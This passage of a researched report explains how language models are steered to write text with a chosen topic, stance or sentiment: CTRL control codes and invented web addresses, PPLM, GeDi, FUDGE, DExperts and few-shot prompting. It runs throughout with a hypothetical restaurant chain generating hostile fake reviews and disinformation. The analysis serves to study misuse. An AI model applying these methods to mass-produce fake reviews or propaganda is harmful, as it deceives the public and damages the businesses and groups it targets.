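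To show what a code does, Keskar and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed only the code.

| Control code | Source of its training text | Prompt | What CTRL wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Amazon | A knife | It does its job well, and the reviewer's husband cuts meat with it |
| Horror | Reddit forum for scary stories | A knife | Its handle comes through a hole, a woman screams and a spider weeps |
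| Relationships | Reddit forum on relationships | My neighbor is | The neighbour is a jerk, and the writer doesn't know what to do |
| Legal | Reddit forum for legal advice | My neighbor is | The neighbour threatens to sue over the use of a pool |

A secondary code narrows the output further. Given the code for reviews, a rating of 5.0 and no prompt, CTRL generated a review praising a hair product as the best thing the reviewer had used. With a rating of 1.0, it generated one calling a phone case "a complete waste of money". The rating set the sentiment but not the product, so a company that wanted to attack a particular phone case would also need a prompt that named it.

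Users can also combine codes that never occurred together in training. Keskar and colleagues put the code for a dieting forum in front of a translation template, and CTRL wrote alternating lines of English and German about losing weight.

A code shifts the model's probabilities, but the program still has to choose each token. The compromise between accuracy and repetition that Keskar and colleagues proposed is called penalised sampling. If uᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of the token is

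pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / (T · I(i))) / ∑ exp(uⱼ / (T · I(j)))

where I(i) equals θ if the token has already appeared in the generated text and 1 if it has not. They recommend θ ≈ 1.2 and always taking the most probable token. Suppose that "soup" has a score of 6.0 and "broth" a score of 5.5. The first time, the program picks "soup". After that the penalty cuts its score to 6.0/1.2 = 5.0, and "broth" wins. If the model gave "soup" a score of 7.0, it would survive the penalty with 5.8. The formula does the opposite of what it should with negative scores, because dividing −6.0 by 1.2 gives −5.0 and makes the repeated token more likely.

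As with GPT-3, always taking the top token sacrifices variety, so a hundred different reviews would need a hundred different prompts.

### Invented web addresses

CTRL's most flexible code is "Links", which marks text from an open copy of the web collection that OpenAI made for GPT-2. In the training data, each of these documents began with its web address. The address of a news story often contains the outlet, the section, the date and a few words from the headline. CTRL learned how each part relates to the text that follows, so a user can make up an address for a story that does not exist and have CTRL write it.

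Keskar and colleagues gave CTRL an invented CNN web address for a story about a US president meeting the British prime minister, and changed only the year. CTRL wrote about George W. Bush and Tony Blair for 2007, Barack Obama and David Cameron for 2014, and Donald Trump and Theresa May for 2018. The effect is impressive, but the details are unreliable. The first address was dated September 2007, almost three months after Gordon Brown had replaced Blair. The 2018 story reported that Trump and May were meeting for the first time, although they had met in January 2017.

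Other parts of the address also affect the generated text. An address containing the words "star spotted" produced text about an astronomical discovery when the outlet was CNN, and about Winona Ryder out with friends in Manhattan when it was a celebrity news site.

In September 2019, soon after CTRL's release, a programmer tested whether invented web addresses could make the model write fake news on chosen topics. He used the full model, always took the most probable token, and edited the output only by cutting off the ends. An address about a second season of the cancelled television series *Firefly* produced a plausible entertainment story with a cast list and a quotation from a supposed Fox executive who worked for another network. An address about the Massachusetts Institute of Technology solving a famous problem in computer science produced the right headline, but the solution was credited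 to the University of Massachusetts Amherst in the first sentence.

The most informative test changed a single word. The programmer gave CTRL a web address in the style of the *Washington Post*, worded to indicate that Donald Trump liked the video game Fortnite, and CTRL wrote a story in which he played it on his phone. The programmer then replaced "likes" with "despises". The new story was headlined "Trump despises Fortnite", but its first sentence called the game his new favourite, and it mentioned only later that his enthusiasm had waned. The programmer thought that CTRL had adapted very well to the change of tone, but an operator who needed the negative message would probably have had to rewrite the opening.

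### Choosing the topic, the side and the reason

A propagandist usually wants to choose an argument, which takes more than a genre and a headline. Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation*, retrained CTRL to write single-sentence arguments from a code with three parts: a topic, a stance for or against, and an aspect, which is the consideration the argument rests on. A user could ask, for example, for an argument for school uniforms based on their cost. Of all the early work on control codes, this comes closest to what a disinformation campaign needs, although the researchers had benign uses in mind, such as helping students with essays and adding opposing views to one-sided discussions.

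No large collection of arguments had such labels, so Schiller and colleagues made one with classifiers. They chose eight controversial topics and gathered up to 1.5 million documents on each topic from each of two sources, a general web crawl and Reddit. Programs split the documents into sentences, picked out the arguments, sorted them by stance and marked their aspects. To train the program that marks aspects, the team first paid crowd workers to label 5,032 arguments. They then grouped arguments with the same topic, stance and aspect under one code. They trained one model on the web data and another on the Reddit data, each with up to 1.6 million sentences. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

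They then generated 7,991 arguments and checked whether each one mentioned the aspect in its code. The web model did so 74 per cent of the time and the Reddit model 79 per cent. For comparison, they trained another model on codes that contained only the topic and stance, then gave it codes that also included the aspect. Its arguments mentioned the aspect only 8 per cent of the time, even though every aspect occurred somewhere in its training text. Evidently, a model must be trained with a label in its control codes before that label gives much control over what it writes.

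Stance was harder to measure. Schiller and colleagues used a classifier, which labelled about 14 to 16 per cent of the generated sentences as non-arguments. For the two stances, F1 scores, which combine false alarms and missed cases on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.78 to 0.83. These figures may be too high because the same classification service had labelled the models' training data. If a model had learned the service's mistakes, the classifier would count them as correct.

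In the 2021 version of their paper, Schiller and colleagues also reported a human evaluation. Two language-processing researchers compared 100 generated arguments with human ones from debate websites. They judged 83 per cent of the generated sentences fluent, and in a third of the pairs they found the generated argument at least as convincing as the human one. They often disagreed about which argument was more convincing, so the one-third figure is only a rough guide.

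These results allow a crude estimate of the usable share. For the web model, 74 per cent of the sentences had the right aspect and 84 per cent counted as arguments. If these properties and fluency were independent of one another, the share with all three would be

0.74 × 0.84 × 0.83 ≈ 0.52

If a quarter of those took the wrong side, 39 per cent would remain, well above Musser's average break-even point of 25 per cent. However, these are single sentences on familiar topics, and whole posts would fail more often.

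Even a sentence that follows its code exactly can be a poor argument. In reply to the objection that uniforms affect pupils' individuality, the model wrote that a uniform helps students to feel comfortable "expressing their own individual style". When it had to defend nuclear energy on the subject of radioactivity, it claimed that the waste would decay away in about 300 years, but spent fuel contains plutonium with a half-life of about 24,000 years. The model supplied that false claim itself, since the code specified only the topic, side and aspect.

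Later work tried to control the reasoning as well. *ArgU* (2023) describes a generator with codes for the stance and for the argument scheme, the pattern of reasoning that an argument follows. The generator first writes a template of the argument's structure and then turns it into the finished text. Its training data covered six topics, again including school uniforms and nuclear energy.

### Where the control runs out

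A code taken from the source of a text is a weak guide to what the text will claim, because people with opposing views often write in the same places. Keskar and colleagues demonstrated this by running CTRL in reverse. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each code for an existing sentence:

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) · p(c)

CTRL's developers treated all sources as equally likely beforehand and ranked them by how well they fitted various statements. Reddit's science forum was in the top three both for "Global warming is a lie" and for the statement that global warming is a real phenomenon. Asking CTRL for text in the style of that forum would therefore make global warming a more likely topic without determining which side the text took.

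Turning up the strength of a code does not solve this problem. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with labels for the topic and format of each text but left 10 per cent of the texts unlabelled. Such a model can score every token twice, once with the code and once without. The program then combines the scores:

uᵢ = uᵢ(no code) + γ · (uᵢ(code) − uᵢ(no code))

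With γ = 0 the code has no effect, and γ = 1 gives ordinary conditional generation. A higher γ exaggerates the difference the code makes. If a token scores 2.0 without the code and 3.0 with it, γ = 2 raises the score to 4.0.

Fan and colleagues gave a model the opening "Julius Caesar was assassinated because" and the code for a personal blog about fashion and beauty, then varied γ, the strength of the code's influence. With γ = 0, the model wrote that he was trying to become king. With γ = 1, it wrote that his assassins feared his power, then turned to the Roman wardrobe. With γ = 2, the reason was "his taste in makeup", and with γ = 4, it was that he wore too much jewellery. Raising γ made the text fit the topic better but made it less accurate. A propagandist might accept a false reason but would want to choose which false reason the model gave.

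Labels can also make a model dependent on them. When Gao and colleagues trained a model only on labelled text and then used it without labels, its average test score was 50.3, compared with 55.7 for a model trained without labels. They avoided this loss by removing the labels for the last 10 per cent of training. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that training with labels improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not short ones. The models were worse at identifying the kind of text when the prompt was short.

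Cost was a bigger obstacle for individuals than for organisations. CTRL and Grover each took about two weeks to train on 256 cores of Google's specialised processors, or roughly 86,000 core-hours. At the 30 cents per core-hour that Zellers and colleagues give, that comes to about $26,000 per model. They spent another $10,000 collecting Grover's data, and they thought real adversaries could easily carry out such a project. Schiller and colleagues needed far less computing because they started from the already trained CTRL.

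The harder limit is that someone has to choose the codes and label the data before training begins. When Schiller and colleagues gave their model a topic outside the eight it was trained on, it repeated the input nonsensically. The restaurant chain therefore could not simply type in "independent restaurants", "against" and "hygiene". An invented web address would work better, since CTRL can combine familiar words in new ways, but the resulting news story might change its stance halfway through. To get a dependable code, the chain would have to collect examples and retrain the model, as with fine-tuning.

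## How do plug-and-play methods steer a model without retraining it?

A plug-and-play method steers an existing language model with a much smaller program, the attribute model, which scores how strongly a text shows the property the user wants. The large model's parameters don't change, so the user doesn't have to train a new model with labels, as CTRL's developers did, or fine-tune a separate copy for each message. The restaurant chain could download GPT-2, add a classifier that recognises hostile reviews, and swap in a different one when it wanted praise for its own desserts.

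Dathathri and colleagues popularized the approach in 2019 with PPLM (Plug and Play Language Model). Faster methods followed within about a year.

### Splitting the problem with Bayes' rule

PPLM starts from Bayes' rule:

p(x | a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)

The left side is the distribution of texts with the attribute a, which a campaign wants to sample from. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so a program can multiply the two factors on the right and then rescale the results to add up to one. An ordinary language model supplies p(x). The attribute model, a classifier, supplies p(a | x), the probability that a given text has the attribute. Training a language model takes much more compute than training a classifier, and the rule lets people combine one language model with any number of classifiers.

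Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three words can follow "The chicken was", and that the user wants a negative review.

| Next word | Language model | Score for "negative" | Product | Rescaled | Rescaled after squaring the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| cold | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| dry | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

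"Delicious" drops from the most probable word to the least. "Cold" ends up more probable than "dry", although "dry" has the higher score, because the language model initially gave "cold" more probability. Squaring the scores makes "dry" more probable than "cold". The exponent on the score therefore controls the strength of the steering. An exponent of 0 leaves the language model unchanged, 1 gives Bayes' rule, and higher values give the attribute more weight relative to ordinary usage.

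The products add up to 0.44. A filter that kept each of the model's own choices with a probability equal to its score would give the same rescaled distribution, but it would discard 56 per cent of those choices. Steering is meant to generate only the texts that such a filter would keep.

No program can do this multiplication for every possible text, so it has to apply the rule one token at a time. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, write the rule for the i-th token as

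p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎, a) ∝ p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎) · p(a | x₍≤ᵢ₎)

The last factor is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, given only its beginning and the candidate token. Most classifiers learn from complete texts and may misjudge a fragment. Calculating this factor is also slow, because a classifier that reads one text at a time would have to run 50,257 times, once for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary, to pick the next token.

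### How PPLM changes the next token

PPLM avoids the 50,257 runs by changing the network's record of the text so far. Each layer of a Transformer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token it has processed. To predict the next token, the network compares the current position with the stored keys to set the weight of each earlier token, then adds up the values in those proportions. Earlier text can influence the prediction only through these stored numbers, which Dathathri and colleagues call the history, Hₜ. They describe their changes to it as gradual reinterpretations of the past. With an altered history, GPT-2 continues "The chicken was" as if those words came from a complaint.

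For each new token, PPLM begins with an ordinary forward pass. GPT-2 calculates its next-token probabilities, and the attribute model uses them to estimate p(a | x). A backward pass then calculates the gradient, which gives, for every stored number, the direction and size of its effect on log p(a | x). Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust a model's parameters, but PPLM applies it to the history. It adds a small step to a running change, ΔHₜ, which starts at zero:

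ΔHₜ ← ΔHₜ + α · ∇ log p(a | Hₜ + ΔHₜ) / ‖∇ log p(a | Hₜ + ΔHₜ)‖^γ

Here ∇ is the gradient, ‖ ‖ is its length, and α is the step size, which is PPLM's strength setting. With γ = 1, the value for sentiment, each step has length α regardless of the gradient's length. PPLM takes three steps per token for topics and ten for sentiment. GPT-2 then runs again with the altered history Hₜ + ΔHₜ to produce new probabilities, and the program samples a token from the ten most probable. The procedure then repeats for the next token.

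Left unchecked, the gradient soon leads to text that scores well with the attribute model but no longer reads like language. Dathathri and colleagues added two safeguards. One is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the steered probabilities p̃ have moved from the original probabilities p:

KL = ∑ p̃ᵢ · log(p̃ᵢ / pᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. In the chicken example, it is 0.35 for the ordinary scores and 0.64 for the squared ones. PPLM multiplies the divergence by 0.01 and includes it in the gradient, so each step balances moving toward the attribute against staying close to the original model.

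The other safeguard, geometric mean fusion, acts after the update. The program samples from a blend of the two distributions,

p̃ᵢ^g · pᵢ^(1−g)

rescaled to add up to one, with g between 0.8 and 0.95. The blend barely affects words that were reasonable from the start, but it holds back words that GPT-2 would almost never use. If steering has raised a token from one in a million to 0.30, a g of 0.9 cuts it to about 0.085 before rescaling.

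### Word lists and one-layer classifiers

The simplest attribute model for PPLM is a list of words, and it needs no training at all. Its score is the total probability that the listed words have of coming next:

log p(a | x) = log ∑ p(w)

where the sum runs over the list. If a list about kitchen hygiene contained "filthy", "greasy" and "mouldy", with probabilities of 0.002, 0.005 and 0.001, the total would be 0.008 and its logarithm −4.8. The list for the topic of space has only 18 words, including "planet", "orbit" and "astronaut".

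PPLM changes the history and not just the listed words' probabilities, so related words become more likely too. One text steered towards science used "question" and "philosophers" before it reached "laws", its first word from the list. Dathathri and colleagues compared PPLM with a cruder method that multiplies the probability of each listed word by 11. PPLM put 47.8 per cent of texts on topic, and the cruder method put 35.7 per cent.

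A list of words cannot capture every attribute, so for sentiment PPLM uses a classifier trained on film reviews that people had rated. The classifier averages GPT-2's internal output over the text and applies a single layer of weights. It needs about 1,000 parameters per attribute, compared with 345 million in the version of GPT-2 it steers. A program cannot calculate a gradient through a random choice of token, so PPLM gives the classifier a blend of all possible next tokens, each weighted by its probability. The gradient then shifts those probabilities.

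The film-review classifier also works on other subjects. With positive steering, the model continued the opening "The chicken" by describing the chicken as "wonderfully moist" and the sauce as excellent. With negative steering, it wrote "The chickenpox epidemic may be over", followed by a warning about the flu season. The sentiment was negative as intended, but the text was no longer about food and would be useless as a fake restaurant review.

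Steering too strongly degrades the text. Dathathri and colleagues steered text beginning with "The potato" towards science, using different step sizes. At 0.0001, the text covered vitamins and minerals. At 0.01, the usual setting, it described researchers at Johns Hopkins University. At 0.05, it mentioned a laboratory and then repeated the word "experiment" over and over, and at 0.1 the repetition began almost at once. Stopping the updates after 20 tokens greatly reduced the problem, since the topic was already set by then.

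### What human judges found

Dathathri and colleagues hired nine annotators to compare pairs of texts and say whether one, both, or neither had the wanted attribute. Three annotators judged each pair, and the majority decided. The annotators also scored each text's fluency from 1 to 5. Each version of GPT-2 in the table wrote 420 texts for the topic test and 90 for the sentiment test.

| System | On topic | Fluency, topic test | Right sentiment | Fluency, sentiment test |
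|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| GPT-2 with PPLM | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| GPT-2 with PPLM and ranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |
| CTRL | 50.0% | 3.63 | 76.7% | 3.54 |

To rank drafts, the program generates ten steered ones, drops the most repetitive, and keeps those with the best attribute scores (three out of ten for topics and one out of ten for sentiment). Nearly all the gain on topics comes from steering, but for sentiment, steering alone did no better than ranking unsteered drafts, which had reached 41.5 per cent, and it lowered fluency by three quarters of a point. Steering and ranking together did far better on sentiment than either alone, probably because steering makes good drafts common enough for the program to find one by ranking.

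PPLM's near tie with CTRL is striking, because CTRL has more than four times as many parameters as the GPT-2 model that PPLM steers and learned its control codes in training. But the comparison is small, with only 100 topic texts and 30 sentiment texts from CTRL, which had no code for two of the seven topics and generated only one text per opening. When annotators compared the two systems directly, PPLM led by 56 to 50 per cent on topic and trailed by 70.0 to 76.7 per cent on sentiment, a difference of 21 texts to 23 out of 30 each.

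The share of texts that were on topic also varied widely by topic. All 20 of CTRL's religion texts were on topic, since it has a code for Christianity, but only 5 of its 20 legal texts were. For PPLM with ranking, the share ranged from 27.2 per cent for the military to 69.4 per cent for politics.

### From on topic to usable

The cost model from the discussion of targeted campaigns can be used to estimate roughly how much time this control saves. If a check takes one minute and every on-topic text is usable, PPLM with ranking cuts the reviewing time per usable text from 9.0 minutes to 1.9. Writing the text by hand took five minutes in the restaurant example, so generating it saves time with steering but not without it. A program ranks the drafts, so the extra ones add no reading.

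An operator who needed both a topic and a sentiment had a usable share of about 2.1 per cent without steering. With the steered and ranked figures, and the same assumption that the two are independent, the share would be

0.517 × 0.737 ≈ 0.38

or fewer than three drafts per text. Dathathri and colleagues printed examples that combine a topic with a sentiment, such as politics with a positive tone, but they did not measure how often the combination worked, so 38 per cent is a guess.

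Being on topic is also far from enough to make a text usable. A word list cannot distinguish between the senses of a word. When Dathathri and colleagues combined the opening "The pizza" with the topic of space, GPT-2 described a restaurant with plenty of seating space, including "an outdoor space space". The requested sentiment can also end up applied to the wrong thing. Given "The food is awful" and steered towards positive sentiment, the model generated a text that agreed the food was bad, then switched to enthusiastic praise of a rock musical. If only 30 per cent of on-topic texts also took the right side and had no embarrassing faults, the usable share would fall to about 16 per cent. Each usable text would then take 6.4 minutes of checking, and the chain would do better to write by hand.

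### PPLM's cost in computing time

The cost model treats computing as nearly free. That assumption is less safe for PPLM, which runs forward and backward through the large model several times for each token. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) reports that the largest GPT-2 took 0.06 seconds per token by itself and 3.1 seconds with PPLM. At that speed, a 500-token article takes 26 minutes instead of 30 seconds, and ten drafts to rank take more than four hours if the program writes them one at a time.

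Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020), who included some of PPLM's inventors, worked on this problem in *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*. They applied PPLM to a chat model trained on Reddit conversations, but generating each token took 148.5 seconds on their graphics card, far too slow for a conversation. They therefore used PPLM to write sample replies with each attribute, then trained an adapter on those replies. An adapter is a set of small extra layers placed between the model's existing ones, and it added less than 1.5 per cent to the model's parameters. With an adapter, the model took 0.123 seconds per token. It also produced the right attribute more often, in 70.0 per cent of replies against 49.5 per cent for PPLM, as judged by a separate classifier.

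However, the adapters had a narrow vocabulary. Negative replies kept repeating "horrible", "terrible" and "worst", and positive ones "beautiful" and "wonderful". One such reply looks natural, but a few hundred restaurant reviews built on the same adjectives would seem to share an author. Madotto and colleagues also found that the preceding conversation limited their control. The model could take up almost any topic after an open question, but a steered reply to a specific question could seem abrupt and out of context.

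### GeDi scores every next token at once

GeDi, from Salesforce, removes most of the delay. Its team included several of CTRL's developers, who had already used Bayes' rule to run CTRL in reverse, estimating which source a sentence came from. GeDi does the same at every token, using a small model to classify and a large one to generate the text.

The small model is a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 that Krause and colleagues fine-tuned with two opposite control codes, such as "positive" and "negative". At each step it runs twice, once with each code, and each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If both codes are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule turns the two probabilities into a score:

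p(a | x₍≤ᵢ₎) = p(x₍≤ᵢ₎ | a) / (p(x₍≤ᵢ₎ | a) + p(x₍≤ᵢ₎ | ā))

where ā is the opposite code. Two runs thus replace 50,257. The scores in the chicken example could have come about in this way, if the text so far fitted both codes equally well:

| Next word | Small model, "negative" code | Small model, "positive" code | Score for "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.1 |
| cold | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.7 |
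| dry | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.9 |
| cinematic | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Comparing the two codes also cancels out the small model's bias toward its training topic, as the last row shows. A model trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" too much probability even when the subject is chicken, but it does so with both codes, so the score is neutral. The word stays unlikely because the large model gives it almost no probability here.

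GeDi multiplies the large model's probabilities by these scores, as in the first table, but first raises the scores to the power of 30. The effect is milder than the exponent suggests because GeDi also spreads the evidence over the length of the text, so a single token moves the score only a little in a long passage. A filter then removes many of the tokens with low scores. To improve the small model's scoring, Krause and colleagues trained it partly to predict text and partly to tell the two classes apart.

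With GeDi, the largest GPT-2 took 0.095 seconds per token, about 33 times faster than with PPLM and only about 60 per cent slower than with no steering. Stiff and Johansson note that GeDi needs a second language model, which is harder to train than PPLM's classifier, though the training took less than a day on one graphics processor. They also thought GeDi's texts stayed more human-like than PPLM's.

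Krause and colleagues tested whether steering works on kinds of text the small model had not learned from. They gave each system the openings of 50 book chapters, and annotators rated how positive the continuations were from 1 to 5. Unsteered GPT-2 scored 3.18. GeDi scored 3.65 with positive steering and 1.98 with negative steering, while PPLM scored 3.53 and 2.62. CTRL scored 2.86 with its positive code and 2.90 with its negative one, so the codes had no useful effect. Roughly 30 per cent of CTRL's texts resembled Amazon reviews.

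This result changes how to interpret CTRL's near tie with PPLM. CTRL learned sentiment from star ratings on Amazon, so its codes work well for reviews but poorly for any other text. The restaurant chain might be satisfied with CTRL, but an operator who needed negative news stories or forum posts would have more reason to choose GeDi.

GeDi can also steer text toward new topics. Krause and colleagues put a topic word in front of each news article and trained the small model to tell matching topics and articles from mismatched ones, using only four topics: world news, sport, business and science. For sport, steering raised the average relevance rating from 1.31 to 3.81 out of 5 and barely changed the rating for language quality. GeDi could then also steer toward topics outside this training, including "space", "history" and "cars". CTRL performed poorly with such unfamiliar codes, and the argument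 generator of Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych had failed on new topics altogether. But GeDi's new topics worked well only after short, neutral openings, and the team tried only topics that fit in one token, which rules out phrases such as "independent restaurants".

### FUDGE and DExperts

FUDGE, from the University of California, Berkeley, predicts what a text will contain, whereas PPLM and GeDi evaluate what it contains so far. Yang and Klein trained FUDGE's classifier by cutting each text off after every token and giving every fragment the label of the finished text. The classifier learns, for instance, that "The waiter took our plates and" often begins a complaint, even though the fragment contains no negative words. When they steered GPT-2 towards the topic of space, it wrote about a "mysterious ship" that would land on Earth. The topic's word list did not include "ship", but that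 word led naturally to "Earth", which was on the list.

Yang and Klein repeated the topic test with the same seven topics and 20 openings. Annotators judged 74 per cent of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 45 per cent of those from PPLM without ranking. The two sets of texts were similarly fluent. Generating all 420 texts took 15 minutes with FUDGE and a few hours with PPLM. FUDGE scores only the 200 tokens with the highest probability under the large model.

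FUDGE also has the best evidence on meeting several requirements at once, which a campaign needs to do. Yang and Klein used it to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with a line that had the right metre, rhymed, and ended a sentence. They trained a separate predictor for each condition and multiplied the scores. FUDGE met all three conditions in 44 per cent of 154 attempts, compared with 21 per cent for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and none for PPLM. However, a computer can check metre and rhyme against rules, and no comparable rules exist for stance or plausibility. Yang and Klein acknowledge that FUDGE cannot guarantee that a text will have the desired attribute.

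DExperts dispenses with the classifier. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tune one small language model on texts with the wanted attribute, the expert, and another on texts with the opposite attribute, the anti-expert. All three models score every possible next token, and the program combines the scores before the softmax:

uᵢ = uᵢ(large model) + α · (uᵢ(expert) − uᵢ(anti-expert))

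This multiplies each token's probability by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to the power of α. With the small-model probabilities from the GeDi example and α = 1, "dry" gets a factor of 0.27/0.03 = 9 and "delicious" a factor of 1/9. After rescaling, "delicious" has a probability of 0.02, "cold" 0.27 and "dry" 0.70. The same small-model probabilities have a stronger effect here than in GeDi because the ratio has no upper limit, while GeDi's score can't exceed 1.

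Liu and colleagues compared how well the methods control sentiment, running all of them except CTRL on the second-largest GPT-2 model. They used a classifier to rate the results. They tested neutral openings, which GPT-2 continues positively about half the time, and openings that GPT-2 nearly always continues with the opposite of the intended sentiment.

| Method | Positive text from neutral openings | Positive text from negative openings | Negative text from positive openings | Seconds per 20 tokens |
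|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.09 |
| PPLM | 52.7% | 8.7% | 10.3% | 25.4 |
| CTRL | 61.8% | 18.9% | 21.0% | not measured |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% | 60.4% | 0.28 |
| DExperts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 64.0% | 0.33 |

The test probably understates what PPLM can do, although the order of the methods is clear. PPLM was so slow that Liu and colleagues tried it on only a tenth of the openings and could not tune its settings for sentiment. They also left out the ranking step, which had nearly doubled its success in the original study. DExperts may have had a small advantage, because its experts were trained on the same collection of film reviews as the classifier that scored their output. However, human raters agreed with the classifier's overall results. When the task was to turn positive openings negative, they preferred DExperts' text to that of GPT-2, CTRL or PPLM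 at least 62 per cent of the time.

The hard openings matter more to a disinformation campaign, because its writers often want to say something bad about a subject that people normally praise. On these openings, negative steering succeeded almost twice as often as positive steering. Liu and colleagues suggest that it is easier to turn a positive opening negative than the reverse, but add that readers may find such a turn unexpected.

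DExperts also needs little training data and only limited access to the large model. Fine-tuning each of the largest sentiment experts took about three minutes and fewer than 5,000 film reviews. In a separate test on avoiding toxic language, about 650 toxic comments were enough to match GeDi. A few people could write several hundred examples of a new narrative, even if none existed before. PPLM needs access to the large model's internals, so it works only with models that people can run themselves. DExperts and FUDGE need only the model's output probabilities. Liu and colleagues used DExperts to steer a small version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's online service, which provided the 100 most probable tokens at each step.

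### What an attribute model cannot set

All these methods control properties that a program can score, and a specific false claim is hard to score. Any word list about hygiene would give "The kitchen had rats" and "The kitchen had no rats" the same score. A sentiment classifier gives a low score to both a savage review of an independent restaurant and an equally savage review of the chain that paid for the first. In the potato example, PPLM made GPT-2 write about science, and the text said that potatoes are more toxic when farmers grow them on genetically engineered wheat. Nobody had chosen this false claim, though someone might find it useful.

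In principle, an operator could train a classifier to recognise one particular claim. Krause and colleagues suggest that their approach may extend to any attribute a program can classify accurately, and one of their experiments comes close to controlling a claim. They gave small models a statement and a code asking for a sentence that either followed from it or contradicted it. Annotators judged that the models produced the right relation in 75.3 per cent of cases after ordinary training, and in up to 81.8 per cent after GeDi's mixed training. But each output was only a short sentence about a statement the user had supplied, and the small models wrote these sentences themselves instead of steering a larger model.

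Length is also an obstacle. Liu and colleagues generated 20 tokens at a time, and Yang and Klein generated 80 in their topic test, which is enough for a social media post or a short review. A news article needs evidence several paragraphs later to support its opening claim, and none of these attribute models measures whether it does.

Dathathri and colleagues tried to give stories a structure by fixing the start of each sentence, from "Once upon a time" to "And, ever since then", and letting PPLM fill in the rest. In one negative story, a young woman lies in hospital and her doctor discovers that she is dying of tuberculosis, not cancer. The patient then becomes a man, the doctor dies, and the patient keeps screaming for help. The story stays bleak and follows the imposed structure, but its events are incoherent.

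All of these methods can steer a model in either direction. With DExperts, reversing the direction only requires changing the sign of α. Liu and colleagues used 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative text. They warn that people could use the technique to generate hateful or extremist material, and Yang and Klein name misinformation as a possible misuse of their own method.

Dathathri and colleagues discuss misuse in one paragraph of their appendix. They mention the wider debate about capable language models, including fears that people will use them to generate disinformation. They show that PPLM can make GPT-2's output less toxic, and they concede that nearly the same mechanism could make it more toxic. They think such possibilities come with any general-purpose technology and believe that "on balance this work creates more value than risks", but they don't estimate either.

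## How is text steered today, and how precisely?

CTRL and PPLM were workarounds for the language models of 2019, which could not reliably follow requests. Later models can, so someone who wants a hostile restaurant review in the voice of a retired teacher can now ask for one in a sentence, without a control code or attribute model. Developers made this possible by building models large enough to pick up a pattern from a few examples, then training them further to follow instructions. Users who want a more lasting or more finely graded effect can fine-tune a downloaded model or change its internal values while it generates text.

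### A few examples in the prompt

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned by predicting the next token, as GPT-2 did. What changed was how much it could infer from its prompt. Suppose a prompt contains five one-star reviews of different restaurants, each three sentences long and each complaining about slow service, followed by the heading for a sixth. The most probable continuation is another short complaint about slow service. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, and in the notation used for control codes the model samples from

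p(x | e₁, e₂, …, e₅)

where the e's are the examples. They do the work of a code that the user makes up on the spot. No parameters change, so the restaurant chain could switch from attacking its rivals to praising its own desserts by replacing the five reviews.

Researchers at CSET gave GPT-3 five recent posts from their own Twitter account. According to Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of 'Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale*, GPT-3 immediately produced more in the same style, and Micah Musser said a few short tweets were enough for it to match their tone, topic and slant.

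Examples are an imprecise way to specify what you want, though, because they don't show which of their shared features matter. If all five reviews happen to mention soup, the sixth probably will too.

### Six writing tasks for GPT-3

CSET's *Truth, Lies and Automation* (Buchanan, Lohn, Musser and Sedova, 2021) is the most detailed early test of GPT-3 as a propaganda tool. It divides the writing in a disinformation campaign into six tasks.

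| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | Basis for the judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many varied short messages on one theme | Researchers' assessment | Excellent, with little human help |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story from a headline | A classifier for newspaper styles | Good, and consistent after fine-tuning |
| Manipulation | A news article retold from a new point of view | A small study | Reasonably good, with little oversight |
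| Seeding | New conspiracy stories in the manner of QAnon | Researchers' assessment of the style | Easy imitation, unknown effect on followers |
| Wedging | Messages that set social groups against each other | Researchers' assessment | Credible within minutes, with human help |
| Persuasion | Arguments on two foreign-policy questions | An opinion survey | Some respondents changed their position |

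The evidence is uneven. QAnon is a conspiracy theory that grew out of cryptic anonymous posts, and a style can be easy to copy when the originals make little sense, so the seeding result shows less skill than it may seem to. Vice also reports that, for ethical reasons, the researchers did not test their imitations of the posts on the public.

Elaboration had the clearest measure. The researchers gave GPT-3 headlines from the *New York Times*, the *Epoch Times* and China's *Global Times*, and a classifier judged whether each article fitted its outlet. Only 52 per cent of the articles written from *New York Times* headlines did. The team then fine-tuned the much smaller GPT-2, which Lohn said took half an hour, and the results improved considerably. In an interview on CSET's website, he cautioned that the classifier was the team's own. It also measured an outlet's style, which is easier to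 copy than an argument.

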